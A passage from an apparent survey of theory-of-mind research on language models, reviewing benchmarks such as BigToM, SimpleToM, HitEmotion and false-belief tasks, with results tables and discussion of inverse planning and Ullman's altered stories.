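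The ratings of how strong each emotion would be are more revealing because they don't force a choice. The models based them mainly on the outcome and on fairness, and hardly at all on who was responsible. When a scenario said that the character found the situation unfair, some models, including Gemma, predicted strong anger whatever the two people had done. Models made a similar mistake on OpenToM. In both tests, they seem to link an emotion to one striking cue (unfairness in these scenarios, an unkind person in OpenToM) and give too little weight to the rest of the situation.

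Yeo and Jaidka also ran the test in reverse. In another 150 prompts, they stated the emotion and asked what had happened and how the character saw it. The models generally linked anger, disappointment and regret to the same outcome, in which the character cooperates and the other person doesn't. They rarely chose the outcome in which both people defect, although it is just as bad for the character. All four models could tell that joy goes with reaching a goal and anger with missing it. But they did not reliably infer the character's belief about who was responsible, and Llama's answers on that point did not differ significantly between emotions.

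### Hidden feelings and feelings that contradict the words

People may also hide what they feel or say the opposite. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines 24 existing datasets of video, sound, images and text into a benchmark called HitEmotion, with 20,114 items at three levels. At the lowest level, a model names an emotion that someone shows, for example in their face or voice. At the middle level, it relates the emotion to its context, such as what the emotion is directed at. At the highest level, it explains what caused an emotion or why people are laughing, or judges whether a speaker is being sarcastic.

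Luo and colleagues found that even the best models had serious weaknesses at the highest level of HitEmotion. They take this, together with *EmoBench*, a 2024 test of 400 multiple-choice questions, as evidence that models struggle when inferring an emotion requires taking another person's perspective. This fits the idea that emotions become hard to identify when nobody shows them. But all ten tasks at the lowest level of HitEmotion have a fixed set of answers, while four of the six at the highest level require the model to write its own. This difference in format could explain part of the drop, much as the mix of benchmarks exaggerated the gap in *Jev-ToM*. HitEmotion also has no matching set of questions about beliefs.

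However, GPT-5.1's near-perfect score on the hidden-feelings task in *CogToM* shows that hidden emotions are not always hard to infer, although GPT-5.1 is a far stronger model than any that Xu and colleagues tested. Stories about hiding a feeling tend to follow a familiar pattern, in which a child gets a disappointing present and smiles anyway. A model that has learned this pattern can answer without inferring much about the particular child.

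### Is implicitness the cause?

It is plausible that models do better on emotions than on beliefs in DynToM partly because its stories name the emotions. Models have no general talent for emotions that would explain the gap. On OpenToM, where the text leaves out the observer's feelings, GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers were about as weak on attitudes as on beliefs. On ToMATO, where the text leaves out all the characters' thoughts, first-order scores for emotions and beliefs were almost equal.

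But being unstated probably doesn't explain why both beliefs and emotions are hard, because the same help works much better for beliefs. Writing out the reasoning or spelling out what a character knows raised location scores by 15 to 42 points, but attitude scores by only 4 to 11. Some unstated emotions are also easy, such as Xiao Ming's happiness at his promotion in *CogToM*, while even a model trained on the unstated attitudes in OpenToM did poorly on them.

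Whether the most obvious cue leads to the right answer may predict a model's performance better than whether the text states the mental state. The obvious answer about Xiao Ming is correct, but the obvious answers are wrong when they place an unseen move in an observer's knowledge or assume that Sam will be grateful for Amy's kind gesture. Written reasoning can correct the mistake about the object's location because a definite rule applies, namely that someone who didn't see the move doesn't know about it, but there is no equally simple rule for working out how much Sam will mind.

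Xu and colleagues rejected and rewrote drafts that contained words such as "smile" and "upset", so some stories exist in two versions that differ in little more than whether the text reveals the character's feeling. Comparing a model's attitude scores on the two versions would test more directly how much stating an emotion helps. Adding a sentence such as "Amir knew the scarf was in the donation bin" would allow the same test for beliefs.

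## BigToM and SimpleToM: from actions to beliefs and from beliefs to actions

Actions are one of the main clues to what a person believes, and beliefs help predict actions. Two benchmarks test whether language models can make both inferences. In BigToM, GPT-4 almost always inferred a character's belief correctly from what the character had seen, but often failed to infer it from what the character did. In SimpleToM, models recognise that a shopper doesn't know about a fault in a product, but many then predict that she will act as if she knew. How hard a belief question is therefore depends on the kind of evidence in the text, and a model that can infer a belief may still not use it to predict what someone will do.

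### Three questions about one story

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 200 story outlines for BigToM. Each outline has separate sentences for what a character wants, sees, believes and does, and for an event that changes the situation. The researchers combined these sentences in 25 ways per outline to make 5,000 test items.

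In one outline, Mei is a pearl diver who wants a pearl for her grandmother's birthday. She spots a promising oyster, but an octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. The main questions are of three kinds:

- Perception to belief: Mei notices the octopus, or she doesn't. Does she believe that the oyster contains a pearl? The reader needs P(belief | perception), the probability of each belief given what she saw.
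- Perception to action: Mei notices the octopus, or she doesn't. What will she do? The reader has to infer her belief and then her action, which means adding up P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | perception) over her possible beliefs.
- Action to belief: Mei dives for the oyster, or she looks for another one. Does she believe that the oyster contains a pearl? The text leaves out whether she noticed the octopus, so the reader has to infer that too. The reader needs P(belief | action, desire).

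Every question has two options and comes in two versions. In the true-belief version Mei knows that the oyster is empty, and in the false-belief version she still expects a pearl. A model that failed to account for the octopus would get the false-belief version right by accident, so Gandhi and colleagues also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right. Only some stories state what Mei believed before the octopus arrived. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent when it answered without an example or written reasoning.

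| | Earlier belief left out: true belief | False belief | Both right | Earlier belief stated: true belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception to belief | 99 | 98 | 97 | 91 | 99 | 90 |
| Perception to action | 98 | 81 | 79 | 98 | 92 | 90 |
| Action to belief | 86 | 53 | 40 | 62 | 77 | 40 |

GPT-4 was close to perfect at inferring beliefs from perception. When it inferred them from actions, it got both versions of a story right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most other models of the time scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on individual action-to-belief questions, so they were systematically choosing the wrong belief.

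People also find this inference hard. In the stories that state the earlier belief, 20 participants averaged 82% on true beliefs and 72% on false ones. GPT-4 scored 20 points lower than people on the true beliefs and 5 points higher on the false ones. Gandhi and colleagues think people's mistakes come from uncertainty about whether the character found out. For example, Mei might dive for an oyster even if she knows it is empty.

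Stating Mei's earlier belief did not make the action-to-belief questions easier overall. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 24 points on true beliefs and rose by 24 on false ones, so its average stayed at 69.5%. It chose the stated belief more often, whether or not Mei still held it, so stating a belief helps with a question about that belief only if the character still holds it. Stating the belief did help GPT-4 predict actions, raising its accuracy on the false-belief version from 81% to 92%.

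Asking GPT-4 to think step by step barely changed its accuracy on the action-to-belief questions. Giving it one solved example with written reasoning raised the share of stories it got right in both versions to between 58% and 65%. Gandhi and colleagues point out that a model can copy the pattern of such an example without getting any better at theory of mind. They also checked whether GPT-4 had an advantage because it wrote the stories, and found that it scored about as well on a set written by Anthropic's Claude 2.

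### Newer models on BigToM

In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 1,200 BigToM questions. They pooled the perception-to-belief and perception-to-action questions, which both start from what the character saw, into one pair of table columns and reported the action-to-belief questions in another.

| Accuracy in per cent | From perception: true belief | False belief | From action: true belief | False belief |
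|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.8 | 81.0 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.3 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 96.0 | 93.8 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 88.5 | 63.5 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o with SimToM | 92.5 | 90.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o with AutoToM | 91.3 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

The stories don't state the correct belief, so models have to infer it from other information. They do this well when the text includes what the character noticed. With ordinary prompting, all four models scored 26 to 30 points lower when they had to infer the belief from an action instead.

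SimToM, which has a model first list the events that the character knows about, cut GPT-4o's accuracy on true beliefs from 63.5% to 25% when the model had to infer the belief from an action. This is likely because these stories never mention Mei noticing the octopus, so the model leaves it off the list and then has nothing to explain why she looks for another oyster.

GPT-5.6-Luna's score of 65.0% on BigToM in *Jev-ToM* suggests that some of its belief questions are still hard for models that answer quickly.

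### Maya and the two cupboards

Inverse planning is a theory of how people infer mental states from actions. Planning leads from a belief and a desire to an action: someone who wants biscuits and thinks they are in a certain cupboard opens that cupboard. An observer works backwards, looking for the combinations of belief and desire that would have made the action likely. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

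P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief) × P(desire)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. P(belief) and P(desire) are the probabilities before the observer sees the action, and belief and desire are independent in this form of the rule.

Suppose Maya opens the left of two cupboards. She wants either biscuits or crisps, and she believes either that the biscuits are on the left and the crisps on the right, or the reverse. Before we see which cupboard she opens, all four combinations of desire and belief are equally likely. She opens the cupboard where she thinks her snack is with probability 0.9.

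| Maya wants | She thinks the biscuits are | Probability before | Probability of opening the left side | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | Left | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Biscuits | Right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Crisps | Left | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Crisps | Right | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The probability that she thinks the biscuits are on the left is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as before she moved. From her action we can tell that she probably has one of two combinations of belief and desire, but not which one. If we then learn that she wants biscuits, only the top two rows remain, and the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

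The calculation is symmetrical for beliefs and desires. If we learn instead that Maya thinks the biscuits are on the left, the probability that she wants biscuits rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Inverse planning alone therefore gives no reason why beliefs should be harder to infer than desires. To explain lower scores on beliefs, it needs another premise, for example that texts state desires more often than beliefs.

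BigToM fits this premise, because all its stories state the desire and only some state the belief. But the researchers chose that design, so it isn't evidence about stories in general. John's story in DynToM states two of his beliefs and only one of his intentions. The formula also leaves out emotions, which had the largest lead over beliefs in DynToM. A smile can be evidence of happiness even if the observer doesn't know what the person wants or believes.

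Since BigToM's stories state the desire, its action-to-belief questions might seem as easy as Maya's case once we know that she wants biscuits. They are harder because the character may or may not have noticed a change. Suppose Maya wants biscuits and has always kept them on the left, but her flatmate has swapped the snacks. She opens the right-hand cupboard. If she had an even chance of noticing the swap, the probability that she knows about it is now 0.9. If she had only a 0.1 chance of noticing, it is much lower:

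(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The best answer depends on how likely she was to notice, which the story doesn't specify. A reader who assumes that characters notice only what the text mentions will attribute her choice of cupboard to chance.

### How people infer beliefs and desires

A series of actions can reveal more than a single one. Chris Baker and colleagues tested this on people in 2011, and again in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). Participants watched an animated character look for lunch at food trucks, some of them hidden behind a building. They then judged which food the character preferred and what it had expected to find behind the building. A character who passes one truck, looks behind the building and comes back was evidently hoping for something better there. People inferred the desire and the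 belief together, much as an inverse-planning model did. The model matched their judgements about desires more closely than their judgements about beliefs.

Children master desires before beliefs. Henry Wellman and David Liu found in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2004) that preschool children usually pass tests in a fixed order. They first understand that two people can want different things, then that two people can think different things, then that someone who has not looked in a box doesn't know what is in it. They understand false beliefs next, and last that a person can feel one thing and show another.

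In the two easiest tests, the experimenter tells the child what the other person likes or thinks, then asks what that person will choose or where they will look. The difference between these children's results on desires and beliefs therefore cannot come from having to infer unstated beliefs. Hidden feelings were harder than false beliefs, so children do not generally find emotions easier than beliefs.

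In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) studied which beliefs people attribute to someone whose goal they know. Their 41 participants watched a player in a simple computer game search boxes for keys to reach a treasure chest, then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. The researchers compared these rankings with two measures from an inverse-planning model. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.36 with the probability that a statement was true, but 0.81 with a measure of whether the belief caused the player's latest moves.

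The figure of 0.36 probably understates how much truth matters, because the researchers chose only plausible statements. But the result shows that, among true beliefs, people prefer those that explain an action. The same preference may guide people's answers to DynToM's belief questions, which don't specify what the belief is about.

### GPT-4o on a problem like Maya's

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a problem very similar to the one about the cupboards. Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what is in each container, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. GPT-4o had to infer his beliefs from his desires and choice, his desires from his beliefs and choice, or both from his choice alone.

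Because the box is closer than the basket, Jason should open it unless he thinks it contains only fruit he dislikes. Opening the box therefore reveals little about him, whereas crossing the room to the basket reveals a lot.

The researchers also wrote a version with the same logical structure, in which action films and romances replace the apples and oranges, and a festival visitor chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Someone who reasons from the structure of the problem should make matching inferences in both versions. The correlation between GPT-4o's inferences in the two versions was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires. It was 0.39 when the model had to infer both together.

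If models found it especially difficult to infer beliefs from actions, we would expect the opposite. But the correlations measure consistency, not accuracy, so GPT-4o could have made the same mistakes about beliefs in both versions.

GPT-4o's inferences also did not reliably match its predictions. If it infers a belief from Jason's walk to the basket, it should predict that walk when the prompt says he holds that belief. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no single, general model of how mental states cause behaviour. They tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so newer models may be more consistent.

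### Methods that make the steps explicit

If belief questions are hard because they take several steps, a method that works through the steps should help more with belief questions than with goal questions. Several groups have built such methods by combining language models with inverse planning.

AutoToM has a language model list possible values for each unknown, such as what a character saw and what the character believes, and estimate how likely they are. It then combines the estimates with Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable, such as the character's goal, or includes an earlier moment in the story. Each extra variable carries a small penalty, which keeps the calculation short.

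One of its BigToM stories is about Kavya, a florist who wants to make a bouquet of fresh roses. A monkey damages the roses, and Kavya starts arranging them. AutoToM began with only the state of the roses, what Kavya might have seen and what she might believe, which gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought the roses were fresh. Adding her action and goal raised the probability to 0.97. As in Maya's case, the action became informative once the goal was known.

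Across all of BigToM, AutoToM raised GPT-4o's average on action-to-belief questions from 62.8% to 75.8%, but barely changed its average on questions that start from perception. AutoToM's explicit calculation therefore helped where the inference was longer. BigToM has no questions about goals, so comparing beliefs with goals requires other tests.

MMToM-QA has 600 questions about videos and written descriptions of people searching an apartment for household objects. Half are about beliefs and half about goals. In one, Mark has looked in the stove and several cupboards and is about to open the microwave. If he has been trying to get a salmon, does he think there is one in the microwave? The question includes his goal. When people had both the video and the text, they scored 97.5% on beliefs and 88.5% on goals, so they found the goal questions harder.

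The table shows how three methods changed accuracy, in per cent. MuMA-ToM is a similar benchmark about several people who interact.

| Method and benchmark | Beliefs: before | After | Goals: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM with GPT-4o, MMToM-QA | 55.7 | 88.7 | 32.3 | 62.3 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o, MuMA-ToM | 85.3 | 88.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| Bayesian planner with Llama-3.1-405B, MMToM-QA | 82.0 | 87.1 | 60.0 | 77.1 |
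| LAIP with GPT-4, MMToM-QA | – | – | 34.0 | 67.5 |

The methods don't consistently help more with beliefs than with goals. On MMToM-QA, AutoToM gained 33 points on beliefs and 30 on goals. On MuMA-ToM, it gained 20 points on goals but only 3 on beliefs, partly because GPT-4o already did well on beliefs there.

The Bayesian planner comes from *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025). A large language model estimates how likely each action would be under different beliefs and goals, and a small model trained on household tasks adjusts those estimates. The planner gained three times as much on goals as on beliefs, but these gains measure the help from the small model, because the "before" scores already came from a step-by-step Bayesian calculation. The planner scored 21 points higher on beliefs and 39 points higher on goals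 than GPT-4 answering directly from the text, although it also had a different underlying model and special training.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested their method, LAIP, only on MMToM-QA's goal questions, so their results can't show whether beliefs or goals benefit more. More than half of LAIP's gain came from one of the four kinds of goal question, in which the person's beliefs change during the search. GPT-4 got 2.7% of these right, while LAIP got 80.4%.

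LAIP's restaurant experiment shows that desires can also be hard to infer when they depend on beliefs. A character passes up an open Chinese restaurant to look at a Japanese one, finds it closed and returns to the Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The natural conclusion is that the character likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Given 20 possible explanations, GPT-4o assigned this one a probability of 1.2% when it answered directly. Chain-of-thought prompting raised that to 11.9%, and LAIP to 48.4%. Two other prompting methods increased the probability assigned to a preference for Chinese food, the character's final choice.

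### SimpleToM: knowing that Mary doesn't know

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use what they infer about a person's mind. Each of their 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

- Awareness: Is Mary likely to know about the mould?
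- Behaviour: Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Judgement: Mary pays for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees", "notices" and "believes". In one story, a reader has to know that people cannot see through a Pringles can to answer correctly. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones and events out of a customer's sight. Three annotators had to approve every story. The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of the 21 models, and random guessing would score 50%.

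| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

This counts against the idea that models do badly on beliefs because texts leave them unstated. The story doesn't say that Mary is unaware of the mould, yet the stronger models almost always recognise that she is. They do worse when they have to predict what she will do, often answering as if she knew about it. People were more consistent across the three questions.

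The awareness scores probably overstate the models' ability. Mary and the other main characters never know the hidden fact, so a model that always answered no would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 30 points higher on awareness than the larger Llama-3.2-3B, which suggests that a habit of answering no does affect some scores. The awareness question also asks directly whether Mary knows about the mould, which draws attention to what the model has to consider.

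A preference for negative answers could also lower the judgement scores, because the right answer to those questions is always that the action was reasonable. It would not explain the behaviour scores, since both options describe an action. The gap between awareness and behaviour is therefore the stronger evidence.

BigToM's results may have looked better partly because its stories contain more clues. GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of BigToM's perception-to-action questions about false beliefs even when the story left out the earlier belief, but only 63.0% of SimpleToM's behaviour questions. BigToM's stories mention that the character "does not notice" the change, while in SimpleToM the model has to infer that the character might not notice something.

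Models predicted behaviour much better in stories about health products with false claims than in most other stories. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert in medical situations.

### Reminders and written reasoning

Gu and colleagues tried to help the model by telling it to consider everyone's mental state, asking it to think step by step, or reminding it of its own answer to the awareness question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

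| | No help | Told to consider mental states | Chain-of-thought | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5 | 47.3 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, behaviour | 58.2 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3 | 14.9 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, judgement | 10.0 | 9.9 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

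The reminder raised behaviour scores by 30 to 33 points, although the models had already worked out everything it told them. This supports part of the DynToM researchers' explanation, because stating the mental state in the text does improve scores. But the reminder helped by bringing up a fact the models had failed to use, not by sparing them a difficult inference.

Written reasoning helped less because it can also leave out what the person knows. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o wrote at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It did not mention that the neighbour couldn't know about the snake.

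The October 2026 follow-up, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, calls awareness questions "explicit" and behaviour and judgement questions "applied". On SimpleToM, the three small open models it tested scored 21 to 72 points higher on the explicit questions than on the applied ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Reporting only its overall score of 51.5% would hide this difference, so the researchers recommend reporting explicit and applied scores separately.

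These experiments tested whether models lack the ability to apply what they recognise or have it but fail to use it. A reminder alone raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Briefly training some added parameters on an answered question from a similar story raised it to only 37.1%, but training and a reminder together raised it to 69.7%. Showing Llama the answered question in the prompt, without training, raised it to 66.0%.

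Much of the failure is therefore reversible, but these gains don't prove that the models already had the ability. The right answer to every behaviour question is what an unaware person would do, so a solved example could teach a model to choose that option without inferring what the character knows. Llama's judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0% when the prompt included the answered question. If the example had taught it to reason about the character's knowledge, that score should have risen too.

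The gap is much less consistent in other benchmarks. On OpenToM, the difference between explicit and applied questions ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on DynToM one of the three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. A small difference on OpenToM doesn't show that a model uses the beliefs it infers, because the explicit questions are about attitudes and the applied ones are about the consequences of moving an object. In SimpleToM, by contrast, all three questions depend on the same fact about the same person.

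## The false-belief task: high scores, altered stories and reasoning models

Strong language models get nearly every question right on the classic false-belief task, although they struggle with beliefs in benchmarks such as DynToM. The task's stories never state what the character believes, but the high scores don't rule out that unstated beliefs are always hard for models. Nearly all the stories follow the same script, in which the character ends up mistaken, and a model that has learned the script can answer without working out what the character saw. Small changes to the story made earlier models fail. Reasoning models handle most of these changes, but not all.

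### Kosinski's 40 tasks

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University started the debate about language models and false beliefs with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), in which he gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

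After criticism, Kosinski made the test much stricter. The revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, has 20 tasks about objects that someone moves, like Sally's marble, and 20 about containers with misleading labels. In one of the label tasks, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model has to complete two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend she has found.

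Kosinski added three versions of each story in which the character is not mistaken. Sam looks inside before she reads the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her about the popcorn and she believes it. He also swapped the two foods in all four versions, making eight scenarios with two sentences to complete in each. A model solved the task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly. A model that chose between the two foods at random would do this about once in 65,000 attempts, and one that always repeated the label would fail when Sam had already looked inside.

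The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, again matching six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, as did a version of GPT-3 newer than the one that had solved 70% under the looser rules. Kosinski suggested that something like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language, because people write so much about characters who believe different things.

### Ullman's alterations

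Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, doubted Kosinski's first results. His paper *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) changed a detail in the story about Sam and in another about a cat, so that the usual answer to each became wrong. In the cat story, John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and John comes back. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer when it completed a sentence about the character's belief.

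| Altered detail | What the character should believe | Probability of the wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95 |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing that depends on the label | 98 |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87 |
| The cat is in a glass chest, then in a transparent box | In the box | 94 |
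| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box, and John looks around | On the box | 97 |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | In the box | 97 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the box | 99 |

The version with the friend is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail because beliefs are unstated. The friend tells Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and the story adds that Sam believes her friend. This comes very close to stating Sam's belief outright, yet GPT-3.5 almost always answered "chocolate".

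Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. For example, if a machine correctly answers a hundred problems such as 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it has memorised answers, not that it is 99% of the way to multiplying. Replying to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) similarly asked for tests that rule out learned associations, as researchers do when they study animals.

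GPT-3.5's answers were also unstable. When the bag was transparent, the model still completed another sentence, about what Sam loves eating, with "popcorn" more often than "chocolate". Ullman had at first reported the opposite, but he traced the difference to an extra space before one of the sentences in his prompt.

### The transparent bag, step by step

In the familiar script, a label is wrong, a character reads it, and the character believes it. That predicts "chocolate". Making the bag transparent changes the answer through a short chain of inferences:

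1. Anyone who looks at a transparent bag can see what is in it.
2. Sam has to look at the bag to read its label, so she sees the contents.
3. She recognises them as popcorn.
4. She trusts her eyes over the label, so she believes that the bag contains popcorn.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested which of these inferences the models fail to make. They spelled out one inference at a time in 14 stories with transparent containers and asked each model 20 times per story. In one example of the original task, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. The answer depends on what she thinks she has found. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50%.

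| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| The container is "see-through" | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9 | 36.1 |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
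| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what it says | – | 27.1 |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and visualises what is inside | – | 55.7 |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Adding that she looks at the container helped both models, but they still chose the label more often than not. GPT-4 reached nearly 90% only when the story added that she recognises what is inside. It therefore seems to have failed to infer that someone who looks at something knows what it is.

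The last two rows rule out simpler explanations. A sentence of the same length about recognising the label raised GPT-4's score by only 7 points, so the improvement doesn't come mainly from putting more text between the label and the question, which might weaken the label's influence. Referring to the character's mind isn't enough either, because "visualises" does that too but helped much less than "recognises".

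"Recognises what is inside" comes close to stating the belief, so GPT-4's improvement supports the DynToM researchers' view that stated mental states are easier. GPT-4 failed because it missed a single inference, so a model can fail even when the task does not require a long chain of them. GPT-3.5 stayed near chance even when given that inference, so it must have had other difficulties too.

### General knowledge or theory of mind?

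A model that fails an altered story may lack something other than theory of mind. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman himself, point out that alterations add other demands, such as reasoning about what transparent plastic does. Someone who didn't know the meaning of "transparent" would fail too, even if they understood minds well.

Pi and colleagues' results give evidence both for and against this reply. They describe the missing step, that seeing something usually means recognising it, as common sense, but also as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. It connects what a person perceives with what the person knows, and tests of knowledge in children examine this same connection. The failure therefore concerns the link between seeing and knowing, rather than the physics of plastic or reasoning about a false belief. They also argue that the models were doing more than matching patterns,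 because scores rose sharply on their reworded stories even though these were no closer to Kosinski's originals than Ullman's had been.

The reply doesn't apply to every altered story. It takes no knowledge of materials to work out that Sam knows what she put in the bag herself, or that Mark knows where he put the cat.

However, some of the failures may come from the wording. Readers usually assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. When a story about a transparent bag ends with Sam reading the label, a reader may take this as a hint that the label matters. Ullman found that GPT-3.5 was strongly affected by whether the character read the label at the end. In the question about Mark, the story ends with the statement that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which could suggest that Mark doesn't know about the move either.

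People find the altered stories difficult too. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave them to 757 people, who failed half of the alterations. Ullman was therefore wrong to assume that these changes are trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. The GPT models still did worse than people, as Hu and colleagues note.

### Hurt feelings and missing knowledge in one story

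Strachan and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five tests, and the altered stories were a side experiment. On the ordinary false-belief task, all three models and the human participants scored at or near the maximum, even on stories the researchers had newly written. GPT-4 also matched or beat people at understanding irony, hints and stories about misdirection. It was weak only on the test of faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it.

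In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will get new ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recognised that the person in Jill's position would feel hurt, although the story doesn't mention her feelings. But when asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, they usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. The models answered that the speaker had known in only two of 349 responses.

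This looks like the ordering in DynToM within a single story, with the models identifying the feeling but not what the other person knows. But when the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly. It had made the inference but hadn't given a definite answer earlier because the story didn't settle the matter. So an unstated belief can lower a model's score even when the model can infer it, because the model avoids a definite answer. Most of the benchmarks with multiple-choice questions leave less room for this, because the model has to choose an answer.

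LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three on most tests, answered the faux pas questions almost perfectly and beat the human participants. The right answer to the question about knowledge is always that the speaker didn't know, and further tests suggested that LLaMA2 simply tended to attribute ignorance to people. A tendency to answer "no" could raise the awareness scores in SimpleToM in the same way.

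### Reasoning models on new altered stories

Since 2023, models have learned to handle many of the standard stories. In their February 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman conclude that GPT-4o and early reasoning models solve many standard tests but that simple changes to the tests still cause errors. Even in the standard format, GPT-5.6-Luna, a model that answers quickly, got about a third of ToMi's belief questions wrong in *Jev-ToM*.

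Ullman's stories are no longer a good test, because he published them in full and later models may have trained on them. Hu and colleagues call it "training away" when a developer updates a model on the examples it failed and its score rises, although it works the same way as before. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) therefore uses new stories based on the same kinds of alteration. In one, Jake puts toys in a box, writes a label for it and then reads "nike shoes" on the label. The model must say what Jake believes is in the box.

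They tested four reasoning models and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. A right answer with sound reasoning earned a full point, and an answer earned half a point if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked why. The table lists results separately for two stories in which the moved object stays in plain view.

| | Object in plain view (4 questions) | Other alterations (10 questions) | Total out of 14 |
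|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
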